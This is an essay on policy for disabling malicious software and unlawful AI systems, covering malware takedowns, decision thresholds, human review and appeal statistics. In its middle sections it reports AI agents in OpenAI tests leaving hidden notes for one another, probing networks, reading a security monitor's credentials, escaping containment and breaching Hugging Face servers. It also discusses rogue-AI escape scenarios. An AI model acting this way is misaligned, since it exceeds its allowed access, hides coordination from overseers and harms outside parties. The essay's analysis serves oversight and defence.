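In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch the month before. A week later a second worm, Welchia, used the same flaw to enter computers, where it tried to remove Blaster and patched the flaw. It then searched for more computers to repair, and its traffic overwhelmed their networks.

Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 US Navy PCs. Blaster had not harmed the Navy, whose antivirus software already recognised it. Navy staff were testing the patch before installing it everywhere, because earlier patches had caused trouble. Welchia's code could not distinguish a neglected computer from one whose owner had a reason to wait.

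Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs coped with Blaster but then struggled with Welchia. Welchia also slowed communications at the State Department and shut down cash machines at two financial institutions, according to ATM Marketplace's *Invasion on ATM OS shut down machines in August* (2003). A Veterans Affairs official blamed the department's own failure to install the patch. The department probably should have installed it sooner, but a worm released by a stranger was a poor way to make it do so. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver wrote at the time that the episode should end any enthusiasm for "defensive worms".

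From late 2016, BrickerBot deliberately damaged insecure internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers, to stop criminals from recruiting them into the Mirai botnet. Its anonymous author said that it first tried to secure a device and disabled it, temporarily or permanently, only if that failed. The author claimed 2 million disabled devices in April 2017 (Help Net Security, *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, 2017) and 10 million by December, according to the security company F5, but neither figure comes with proof.

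It was sensible for BrickerBot to attempt a repair before destroying a device, but a failed repair was poor grounds for destruction because it didn't show that the device was dangerous or that nobody needed it. BrickerBot also targeted devices that criminals could take over, even if those devices had never attacked anyone. An enforcement agent that worked on this principle might delete a hospital's licensed model because thieves could steal it.

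F5 had noticed a lull in attacks on such devices in 2017 and suspected that vigilante programs were responsible, but lacked the data to confirm this. It still condemned the project. Owners had to pay for replacements, which might be just as insecure. An insecure device can also do critical work. In *Testimony of Paul Vixie*, Vixie (2014) told a US Senate subcommittee that some of the computers infected by the Conficker worm turned out to control medical equipment, including monitors in operating theatres.

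### How the FBI removed PlugX

The FBI's removal of PlugX from American computers went much better, and the court papers explain how the FBI did it. PlugX lets hackers browse, copy and delete files on a Windows computer, usually without the owner's knowledge. One variant spreads through USB drives. The FBI attributes this variant to Mustang Panda, a hacking group it believes the Chinese government pays. Every copy of the variant tries to contact the same server, because its makers wrote the server's internet address into the code.

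According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, the French security company Sekoia gained control of that server in 2023 and worked out how to make PlugX remove itself. Security Affairs reported almost 2.5 million infections in more than 170 countries. Because cleaning strangers' computers raised legal problems, Sekoia left the decision to each country's authorities and offered them its method. It called this "sovereign disinfection", and more than twenty countries responded, as The Stack reports. In the United States, the FBI worked through French police, who had access to the server.

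The FBI had to establish which computers were infected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, in which an FBI agent requested the ninth and last warrant, describes two tests. A computer had to contact the server and then respond to a command asking for its internet address. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and the agent believed that "many or all" of these contacts came from PlugX. The second test largely removed the remaining doubt, because the command used PlugX's own functions and a computer that had reached the server for some other reason would not have answered.

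The removal command was already built into PlugX. It stopped the program, erased its files and Windows registry entries, and then deleted the program itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions and did not send back the contents of anyone's files. The affidavit gives this result in one sentence and does not specify how many kinds of computer the FBI tested.

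The operation used the malware's own command, which a computer without PlugX could not carry out, so a mistaken identification would have done almost no harm. But the steps in the warrant removed PlugX only from the computer, and an infected USB drive could bring it back. Sekoia had devised a more ambitious method that would run new code and also clean any USB drives plugged into the computer.

The legal authority came from Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country if they are in at least five judicial districts. The government had to show only probable cause, although it had much stronger evidence that each computer was infected. The warrant covered American computers that passed the two tests, and the government did not have to list them in advance. The judge therefore approved a method,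 which the FBI then applied to thousands of machines. The warrant did not allow agents to copy the owners' files or change anything except PlugX.

Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to keep justifying the operation, which still ran for more than four months. The court issued the first warrant on August 28, 2024, and the ninth expired on January 3, 2025. Together they covered nearly the whole period. In the ninth application, the agent reported that thousands of addresses had received the command and that the rate of disinfection was steady, but did not mention complaints. Owners were unlikely to complain, because the FBI had not yet told them about the operation.

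American law normally allows the government to delay notice of such a search by up to 30 days, or longer if the facts justify it. The FBI asked to wait until January 11, 2025, because it expected the removal to take several weeks and feared that early publicity would prompt the hackers to change the malware on computers it had not yet reached. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned on the first day could have waited more than four months for an explanation.

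When the delay ended, the FBI had only the owners' internet addresses, so it planned to send the warrant and a receipt to each internet provider, ask the provider to notify the customer, and publish notices on government websites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* put the final total at about 4,258 computers and networks.

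The FBI did not have to prove who had installed PlugX. The malware's link to Mustang Panda helps explain why the FBI devoted months to the problem, but removing it would have been just as justified if another group had planted it. An enforcement agent will usually need to know who operates an AI model, because that often determines whether the model is lawful.

### Sality and Gootloader

Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, had no central server to seize because its infected computers communicated directly with one another, as The Record explains. Each kept a list of other infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they still responded. On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners used this routine to replace the real machines on these lists with their own servers. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that the operator lost contact with more than 15,000 infected computers.

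CrowdStrike did not delete Sality or the programs it had installed. One of those programs replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with the criminal's, and it can presumably keep stealing until the owner removes it. Sality attaches itself to ordinary programs, so deleting it would have carried a considerable risk of damaging them. But leaving everything in place meant that owners had to remove the malware themselves, and many didn't know their computers were infected. CrowdStrike therefore published signatures for checking whether a computer is infected, including the long encryption keys built into Sality, which a harmless program is unlikely to contain by chance. Shadowserver is working with internet providers to reach the victims.

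The public record contains less about authorisation for the Sality operation than for PlugX. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions the seizure of domains and describes CrowdStrike's work as a collaboration with federal agencies. Neither it nor CrowdStrike's account mentions a warrant for the messages that altered the lists on victims' computers. There may have been one, but victims cannot tell from these announcements what, if anything, a court allowed the company to do to their machines.

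Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers from 2018 onward and helped criminals carry out ransomware attacks that cost American victims about $28.8 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), investigators with court authorisation removed the malware from more than 100 servers in an operation announced on November 12. Some of the servers hosted ordinary websites that criminals had hacked. In June, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026) had announced a similar international operation that cleaned infected WordPress sites and notified victims.

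These cases resemble the medical site more than PlugX does, because the malicious code sat inside a service that innocent people were using. Investigators had to remove it while keeping a shop's or a clinic's website working. The Gootloader announcement does not describe how they tested the removal or whether any site broke, which a regulator would most want to know before copying them.

### Which precautions would have prevented the failures

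The PlugX operation combined a precise signature, a narrow and tested command, a judge's approval, a time limit and notice to the owners. In the earlier cases, testing would probably have kept No-IP's customers online and the Navy's network running, but a better signature would not have. Welchia's author could have released the worm on a small private network and watched the traffic.

Outside authorisation is weaker protection than it seems, since Microsoft had a court order in both the No-IP and Citadel cases. A judge can assess whether a legal claim is plausible but is unlikely to know whether a company's servers can handle billions of queries. The regulator should therefore require test results as well as evidence of a violation. A time limit would have done little to protect No-IP's customers, because most of the harm came in the first few days. It is more useful in a long operation like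 the PlugX removal, especially if each renewal requires a report on errors as well as successes.

Notice serves different purposes before and after a takedown. Warning No-IP a day in advance would have let its engineers disable the hostnames themselves. Telling owners afterward, as the FBI did, prevents nothing, but it gives them a chance to find damage the test missed and to appeal.

Vixie, who helped run the response to Conficker, would put cooperation ahead of all of these. He told the senators that when one company or country acts alone, "the result has usually been catastrophe". Conficker supports his view, because its second version could use 50,000 new domain names a day across 110 countries' registries, and almost all of those registries agreed to help block them. But he overstates the danger. No-IP was Microsoft's tenth takedown, and Infosecurity Magazine noted that security specialists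 had widely praised most of the others. Cooperation matters most when somebody else has information that the enforcer lacks, as No-IP and the Citadel researchers did.

An automated agent could follow most of these precautions more consistently than people do. It could check a registry before every action and start with ten machines before trying a thousand. DARPA's HACCS programme aimed to build such limits into its agents.

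### Judges who hear only one side

In every operation that went to court, the judge approved the request without hearing from anyone who might object. EFF blames this for much of the damage in the No-IP case. Microsoft had told the court that it would let traffic through to other subdomains, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". No-IP could have replied that there were millions and that Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic.

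Defenders of these one-sided hearings reply that a warning would let the criminals escape. Microsoft argued that the botnets' operators would switch to another provider, and the FBI made a similar argument about PlugX. Temporary orders also give the other side a chance to respond later. In its case over the Amadey and StealC malware, Microsoft published a notice that it had obtained a temporary order and was seeking a longer one, and told the defendants how to answer. Lawyers who appear alone before a judge also have a special duty to be candid.

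EFF accepts that secrecy may have been justified toward the criminals, but sees no reason to have kept No-IP in the dark. This seems right, since secrecy is meant to stop a target from fleeing, and an established company with millions of customers rarely has a reason to flee. A later hearing also offers less protection than it appears to. Microsoft returned No-IP's domains before the court ordered it to, and by then customers had been offline for days. When the defendants are unidentified hackers, probably none will appear, so nobody speaks for the bystanders at the later hearing either.

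A regulator could keep an operation secret and still have someone argue against it. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance can appoint security-cleared outside lawyers to present another view. A similar lawyer could argue for the medical site's users. The duty of candour would also suit an enforcement agent, which could be required to attach everything it found that suggests the site is lawful, along with an estimate of who uses it.

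Automation would leave judges less time for such hearings. If an agent submitted 200 requests a day, a judge working eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The judge in the PlugX case avoided this problem by approving a method once, which works only when the method leaves almost nothing to interpretation.

### How far an AI model resembles malware

Deleting PlugX took nothing useful away from the people whose computers it infected, and sending the command to the wrong computer would have done almost no harm. If a wrongful action did one hundredth as much harm as a correct one prevented, the action threshold would be about 1%, and probable cause would be more than enough. The threshold for disabling a hospital's dose checker is 90%, so a regulator that applied the FBI's probable cause standard there would be acting on far too little evidence.

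Malware is also easier to identify as unlawful than an AI model is. Outside a researcher's laboratory, the presence of PlugX on a computer is itself the violation. A hosting company could identify an AI model just as precisely by comparing its file with a known copy, but the same file might be lawful on one hospital's server and unlawful on another's, depending on a licence, an exemption or an agreement between companies that someone may have to interpret. A judge therefore could not safely approve a single method for use in a thousand such cases.

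The owners' wishes also differ. Nearly everyone with PlugX on their computer would have wanted it removed, so the FBI could reasonably act first and explain later. The medical site's operator wants to keep the model running and may have a good reason. If the operator is a hospital group, it can't disappear quickly, so the regulator could write to it before acting. The regulator has a better argument for secrecy if the operator is anonymous and might move abroad within hours.

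Some AI systems would resemble malware more closely, such as an agent that had copied itself onto hacked servers without the owners' knowledge. It would have no lawful users there, its presence would itself be the violation, and the owners would want it removed. The PlugX method would then be a good model, provided that investigators could find a command as narrow as PlugX's self-deletion. They would have less time, however, because a capable AI agent might notice the first removals and change how it communicates. By contrast, Sality's communication system had not changed in twenty years, and CrowdStrike describes every weakness in it as permanent.

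A host or reseller that serves many AI models is more like No-IP. According to Lemos, the security firm OpenDNS found that only 4% of domains using services like No-IP's were malicious. Cisco classed 20% of the requests to such services as malicious. Both figures could be correct, because malicious domains may receive more traffic than others. An agent that learned a fifth of a reseller's traffic came from unlicensed models might wrongly conclude that a fifth of the reseller's customers were violators. Even if they were, cutting off the whole company would punish the other four-fifths.

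When lawful users depend on an unlawful service, an enforcer can sometimes replace it. In 2011 American and Estonian authorities broke up a gang whose DNS Changer malware had made at least 600,000 computers look up internet addresses through the gang's own servers. Switching those servers off would have left the victims unable to use the internet normally. According to Vixie, a court appointed his employer to take over the gang's resources, and he ran clean replacement servers that kept the victims online. A regulator could similarly arrange for a licensed model to answer questions at the medical site's address for a few weeks while nurses found another dose checker.

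The replacement's operator would then see what patients and nurses typed. Vixie's team recorded only each victim's internet address, the time and a port number, not the websites people looked up. The regulator would need a rule at least as strict, because a question about a drug dose can reveal an illness.

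## Pausing, disabling or deleting: how the response changes the proof required

The threshold formula compared two options, suspending the medical site or holding back. In practice the agent has several possible responses, and some do far more damage than others when the agent is wrong. An operator can quickly resume a paused model. Disabling the model takes the service down until the operator sets it up again. Deletion destroys the weights and data, which an operator without a backup can never recover.

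Suppose officials assign these costs, in arbitrary units, to the possible outcomes for an ordinary website:

| | Target is in violation | Target is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | 100 | 0 |
| Pause it | 10 | 5 |
| Delete it | 0 | 400 |

A paused violator still costs 10 units because the regulator has to guard a stored model that someone might steal or restart. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected costs are

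waiting: 100p

pausing: 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

deleting: 400(1 − p)

Pausing has a lower expected loss than waiting when 5 + 5p < 100p, which means p > 5/95, or about 5.3%. Deleting has a lower expected loss than pausing when 400(1 − p) < 5 + 5p, which means p > 395/405, or about 97.5%. Between those figures, pausing has the lowest expected loss of the three. At p = 50%, for example, the expected loss is 50 units for waiting, 200 for deleting and 7.5 for pausing.

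If the agent could only wait or delete, it should delete when the probability of a violation is above 80%. Being able to pause lets it step in much earlier and gives it a reason not to delete anything until it is nearly certain. Stepping in early also leads to many mistakes. At the 5.3% threshold, the agent pauses 18 lawful services for every violator, and the total harm is 100 whether it pauses them (18 × 5 + 10) or waits.

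Given these losses, a single alarm from the 95% detector in the earlier example (a 1.9% probability) does not justify even a pause. Two independent positive tests (26.5%) do. Four (99.2%) would justify deletion if the agent's probabilities were accurate, but few agents are calibrated well enough to tell 97% from 98%. If an agent reports 99% for each of 100 sites and is right about only 95 of them, deleting them all causes a loss of 2,000 units, compared with 975 for pausing them all.

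The table's zero for deleting a real violator also understates the harm, because deleting the logs destroys evidence of who used the model and for what. If that loss is 10 units, deletion is no better than a pause against a real violator and far worse against a lawful operator, so no degree of certainty makes it the better choice.

Disabling a model requires more proof than pausing it and less than deleting it. If disabling carries a loss of 4 units when the operator is a violator and 60 when the operator is lawful, it is better than pausing once the probability of a violation exceeds about 90%. Deletion is better than disabling only above about 98.8%.

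### When a pause is itself dangerous

These figures assume that a lawful operator loses little from a pause. At the hospital group, nurses lose their dose checker whether or not it has a licence. If losing it adds 80 units of harm, pausing does 90 units of harm when the model is unlicensed and 85 when it is lawful. Pausing then does less expected harm than waiting only if the probability that the model is unlicensed exceeds 85/95, or about 89%, which is close to the 90% threshold used earlier for suspending this site. If the interruption adds 90 units or more, no probability below certainty justifies a pause. Deletion would not help, because it would leave the nurses without the tool for much longer.

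Even a brief pause can do irreversible harm if the harm happens quickly. A website that is down for an hour loses an hour's business, but pausing a model that controls part of an electricity grid might do most of the damage in the first minute. Restoring the model quickly would not undo that damage.

A harmless pause can also become harmful if nobody reviews it. Suppose a lawful service loses 5 units a day while paused and the regulator's staff take 20 days to reach the case. The operator then loses 100 units, and the threshold for imposing the pause rises from 5.3% to about 53%. The regulator should therefore set an expiry date for each pause, after which the model restarts unless a person has reviewed the evidence and renewed the order.

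*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". It does not specify that state, which would differ from one service to another. A dose checker might finish the calculation in progress and then direct nurses to the hospital pharmacist. A grid controller might hold its last settings while engineers took over. An outside enforcement agent usually can't arrange either, so it would need the operator's help or a shutdown procedure that the operator had already filed with the regulator.

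Narrower responses avoid part of the problem. The hosting company could cut the medical model off from the public internet but leave it available on the hospital's internal network. It could also block questions about children's doses if those were the dangerous ones. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for graduated measures.

### The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI could have paused in June 2026 with little disruption, but did not. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to have no direct access to the internet. During training runs in May, AI agents had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

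On June 27 a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which one machine tries many connections in search of a way in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Artifactory crashed on July 4 under the agents' heavy use. The next day responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This was the kind of pause the table recommends, but OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the importance of the message board. Agents reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories while looking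 for answers to the test. OpenAI linked the breach to its own models on July 20.

OpenAI admits that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't say how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless, so an outsider can't easily judge the decision of June 27. But stopping the run would have delayed a test, and with figures like those in the table, a 6% chance of serious trouble would have been enough to justify that. The July pause gave OpenAI time to repair the flaws it had found, but it failed because the tests restarted before the right people knew what the agents had been doing.

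In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, and had restricted researchers' access to it. It did not announce that it had deleted the model. Stopping every copy was difficult even for OpenAI. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, but six days later they found one more version still running with little traffic.

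### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under the rule OpenAI adopted afterwards, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. Alerts for the most severe activity, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false or pause the activity, so it could continue for about an hour after it is found. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running code on one server to controlling several groups of servers.

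A threshold is the probability at which someone should act, while a burden of proof determines what happens when there is too little evidence to estimate that probability. OpenAI's rule puts the burden on the people who want to continue. If an alarm sounds and the logs are ambiguous, OpenAI's rule requires the experiment to stop, whereas the usual burden would let it run until somebody understood the logs.

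OpenAI also says that the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security staff over a day ahead of the Hugging Face breach. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the monitors will perform, because OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it made the comparison. Detection was also not the main failure, since a tool raised an alarm on June 27 and the people who investigated it let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if the alarm was of the highest severity, unless they could rule out a problem.

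This burden of proof suits a company's own training runs because the company can resume most work from a saved copy and pays for its own false alarms. Those costs can be high. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the new controls increased the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. But OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face, had chosen to take the risk.

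The reversal also corrects for a conflict of interest. A team that wants its results has a reason to dismiss an alarm, and much of the harm from a missed alarm falls on outsiders. If the team estimates a 10% risk as 2%, it will wrongly continue when the threshold for stopping is 5%. Requiring it to prove that the alarm is false makes this optimism less dangerous, although the same people may still decide what counts as proof.

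The rule also depends on a good filter and a working kill switch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, from probes that read a model's internal activity to an automated investigation. If these layers remove most false alarms, staff face fewer cases in which they have half an hour to prove a negative. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed in an incident in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in its filtering of internet names.

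### The same rule applied to other people's systems

A regulator that applied the 30-minute rule to strangers' systems would shut down a licensed hospital service whenever nobody could find the licence in time. The regulator would lose nothing from a mistaken pause, so it would have little reason to reduce its false alarms.

Pausing every flagged deployment can also do more harm than it prevents. In the earlier example, a detector examined a million deployments and raised 50,900 alarms, of which 950 were correct. At 30 minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person 25,450 hours, or nearly 13 years of full-time work. If nobody could check them in time and the agent paused every flagged deployment, the pauses would prevent 85,500 units of harm but impose 249,750 on lawful operators. OpenAI's monitors presumably raise fewer alarms and face a higher base rate, at least in tests that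 ask models to break into things.

Part of the idea still works for other people's systems. Once the agent has good evidence that the medical model exceeds the size limit and that no licence appears under any related company's name, the regulator can fairly ask the operator to produce one, because a licensed operator can do so easily and the agent can never search every place a licence might be. The agent's own evidence should meet the threshold for a pause before the regulator asks, and the operator should have a realistic time to answer. A hospital might get several working days, with the service still running. If an anonymous site is recommending dangerous doses, the agent might pause it before the operator answers, until the operator replies or the order expires.

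### When a person should approve the action

Requiring human approval seems an obvious safeguard, and the AI Act has an unusually strong version for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), in the European Commission's text, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This part of the Act takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

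The Act has this rule because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The same passage allows both reviewers to come from one organisation, and one of them can be the system's own user. Governments can drop the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats a double check as disproportionate, although a wrong match in those settings may lead to an arrest or a deportation.

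Article 14(5) would not cover an agent that identifies unlicensed models, but a regulator could copy it. Its value depends on the reviewers working "separately". If each of two reviewers independently catches 80% of wrong findings, only 4% get past both, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. If the second reviewer merely trusts the first one's signature, 20% still get through. But if each independently rejects 5% of correct findings and both must agree, they also block almost 10% of justified actions.

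Human reviewers often trust automated recommendations too readily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study of flying tasks in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked other instruments less when the automation was present. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. A high volume of actions to review makes this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which AI agents act faster than people can review them and reviewers start approving by reflex. Nobody may notice until something goes wrong, because a reviewer who approves everything produces the same records as one who carefully approves a run of good cases.

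Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause it. An unlicensed operator could set up hundreds of harmless sites that look suspicious, so that reviewers get used to clearing such cases before they see the operator's real site.

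One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Microsoft has argued for asking people to approve only actions that have a high impact or an uncertain basis. But when a machine handles all the ordinary cases, people lose the skills they need for the unusual ones, where their judgment matters most, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The regulator's staff would therefore have to keep investigating some sites from scratch, even if the agent could do it faster.

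*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several other remedies that suit an enforcement agent well. Reviewers can form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. They can write down their reasons whether they agree or disagree, and an auditor can recheck a sample of the cases in which they agreed. At the medical site, a reviewer would see the register entries and the model's answers before seeing the agent's 93% figure.

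None of this helps if the harm occurs before a reviewer can respond, which is the main argument for letting the agent act first. The strength of that argument depends on how a violator's harm and a lawful operator's loss from a pause build up over time. If both build up evenly, a pause of one night has the same 5.3% threshold as a pause of a week. The argument is stronger when a violator does most of its damage early, and weaker when most of a lawful operator's loss comes early.

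OpenAI already uses a pause of this kind for long tasks. A monitor checks for signs that a model is getting around a limit set by its user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. A mistaken pause does little harm, because the user it interrupts can also end it. OpenAI is also building a system that would terminate an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond in time. In the medical case, the closest equivalent would be a short pause that the hospital could lift by entering its licence number, with a penalty for entering a false one.

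Deletion is less urgent than pausing, because a model that has been stopped does little further harm. The regulator can therefore take a few days to get two independent opinions. If the probability of a violation is 98%, there is still a 2% chance that the operator is lawful. A lawful operator would lose some income during those days, but it would lose 400 units if its model were wrongly deleted. Human approval is also worth waiting for before a pause that could endanger patients, unless the model is endangering them more.

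### An AI that may copy itself during any delay

Suppose an AI agent may be trying to copy itself to other servers, and officials rate the harm of an escape at 10,000 units. If an agent that is trying to escape has a 2% chance of succeeding while staff review the alarm, the expected harm of leaving it running rises from 100 units to 300, and the probability of a violation needed to justify a pause falls from 5.3% to 1.7%. Delay also gives the agent time to attack the systems monitoring it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

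The threshold for deletion depends on how reliable the pause is. If a paused agent still has a 1% chance of getting out, pausing a violator causes an expected loss of 110 units, and deletion becomes the better choice when the probability that the agent is a violator exceeds 78%. With a 10% chance, the threshold falls to 28%. These lower thresholds justify deletion on weaker evidence only if deletion works better than a pause. A person who can reach a server to erase a model can usually disconnect the machine, switch it off and lock away the disk. If the agent can escape before that happens, it can probably escape before deletion too. When both methods fail equally often, the threshold returns to 97.5%. Storing the disk securely also causes a much smaller loss than wrongly destroying a lawful model.

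The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows where the agent is. If fifty copies already exist, deleting one achieves little and may warn the others. The regulator would do better to find as many as possible and isolate them all at once. Cutting their outgoing connections might be enough to stop them spreading, and a hospital could keep using its own model if that model was isolated by mistake.

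RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government might do if all of this failed. It considers an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and assumes that the AI poses an imminent catastrophic threat, so it treats the question of proof as settled. It looks for measures that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and excludes local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

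Two of the options would harm almost everyone. The first is to set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth, which could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Strong coverage of an area the size of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, buildings would shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The second is to shut down the internet. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers, which sit at the top of the system for looking up internet names, are headquartered in the United States. Even if all the root servers stopped, most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it.

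Even certainty about the threat can't justify a measure like this if it probably won't work. Suppose a pulse would do half as much harm as the rogue AI. If the pulse were sure to stop the AI, the government would need to be more than 50% confident that the threat was real before using it. If the pulse had only an even chance of stopping the AI, its expected benefit would merely equal the harm it caused even if the government were certain about the threat, so using it would not be worthwhile.

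Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. An embedded kill switch would be desirable but perhaps optional, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The other kind, hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue AI and remove it from infected machines. It would need to be able to hack into those machines, stay there, and defeat an adversary that adapts, while remaining under human control or being reliably aligned with human aims.

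The requirements for strength and control may be incompatible. A hunter/killer AI that has to wait for permission might lose to a rogue AI that doesn't, but one with complete independence might go rogue itself. Vermeer suggests that more computing power could make up for the restrictions, since a government could give its AI whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity. Nobody has tested whether more computing power can make up for less freedom to act.

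A hunter/killer AI would also need fresh evidence for each machine it entered. Even if it were certain that a rogue AI existed, it would still have to establish that a copy was running on a particular hospital's server. PlugX could be identified by a command it responded to and Sality by its fixed encryption keys, but an AI that rewrites itself may have no such signature. The hunter might have to infer a copy's identity from its behaviour, as the medical agent infers a model's size from its answers, and it would have to do this thousands of times an hour. A cap on simultaneous actions would limit its errors but give the rogue AI time to spread. Other defenders might also attack the hunter, because software that breaks into machines and copies itself looks like what they are trying to stop.

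Preparation could ease the conflict between speed and control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and Vermeer argues that coordinating with other countries before a crisis would make more options available. Regulators and hosting companies could agree in advance which evidence justifies isolating a server, test the procedure on real equipment and decide who may extend the isolation. An agent could then isolate a server within seconds under a rule that people had approved after deliberation, but a person would still have to approve any deletion.

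## Notice, appeal and restoration after a wrongful action

Some wrongful actions will get past every check, so the operator of a lawful system needs a way to have it restored. Nobody has yet appealed against an agent that disables other people's AI, but social media users have filed a huge number of appeals against platforms, often over decisions that software made. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, lets users challenge a removed post or a suspended account with the platform or with an independent dispute body.

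According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals gave millions of people a remedy, but these rates cover only disputed decisions, so they don't measure how often the platforms were wrong overall.

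### Why an overturn rate is not a wrongful-action rate

The overturn rate, the share of appealed actions that reviewers reverse, can differ from the share of all actions that were wrongful, because the few people who appeal are not typical and reviewers can make mistakes. Eight platforms alone recorded about 630 million moderation decisions in the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*), so the 165 million appeals over two years cover a minority of decisions, and probably a small one. The totals are rough because all eight platforms' data had problems of timeliness, consistency and completeness, and X filed almost no records for the first 56 days of the period.

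Anthropic's bans are closer to an enforcement agent's work because they cut customers off from an AI model. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the totals for the second half of 2025, and a July update gives them for the first half of 2026. The percentages are calculated from these totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
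| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Suppose the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, and all the appeals in the 2026 column concerned bans in the same column. Then 42,000 of those bans were wrongful and 356,000 were justified, but the figures don't show how many of the other 11 million were wrongful. If all of those were justified, 0.37% of all bans were wrongful. If none of them were justified, 97% of all bans were wrongful. Neither extreme is believable. If unappealed bans were wrongful as often as appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. If they were wrongful a tenth as often, it wrongly banned about 160,000.

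It isn't clear whether the overturn rate is higher or lower than the share of all bans that were wrong. A wrongly banned customer has more reason to appeal than a guilty one, which would make the overturn rate too high. But an innocent customer may switch to a competitor instead of appealing, while someone with a hundred fraudulent accounts may contest every ban because they lose nothing by trying, which would make the rate too low.

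The overturn rate more than tripled between the two periods, and the figures come without an explanation. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate. If 23% of wrongly banned customers appealed in both periods, the wrongful share of bans rose from about 0.5% to 1.6%. Alternatively, wrongly banned customers may have become more likely to appeal. If the wrongful share was 1% throughout, their appeal rate rose from 12% to 37%. The reviewers may also have changed their approach.

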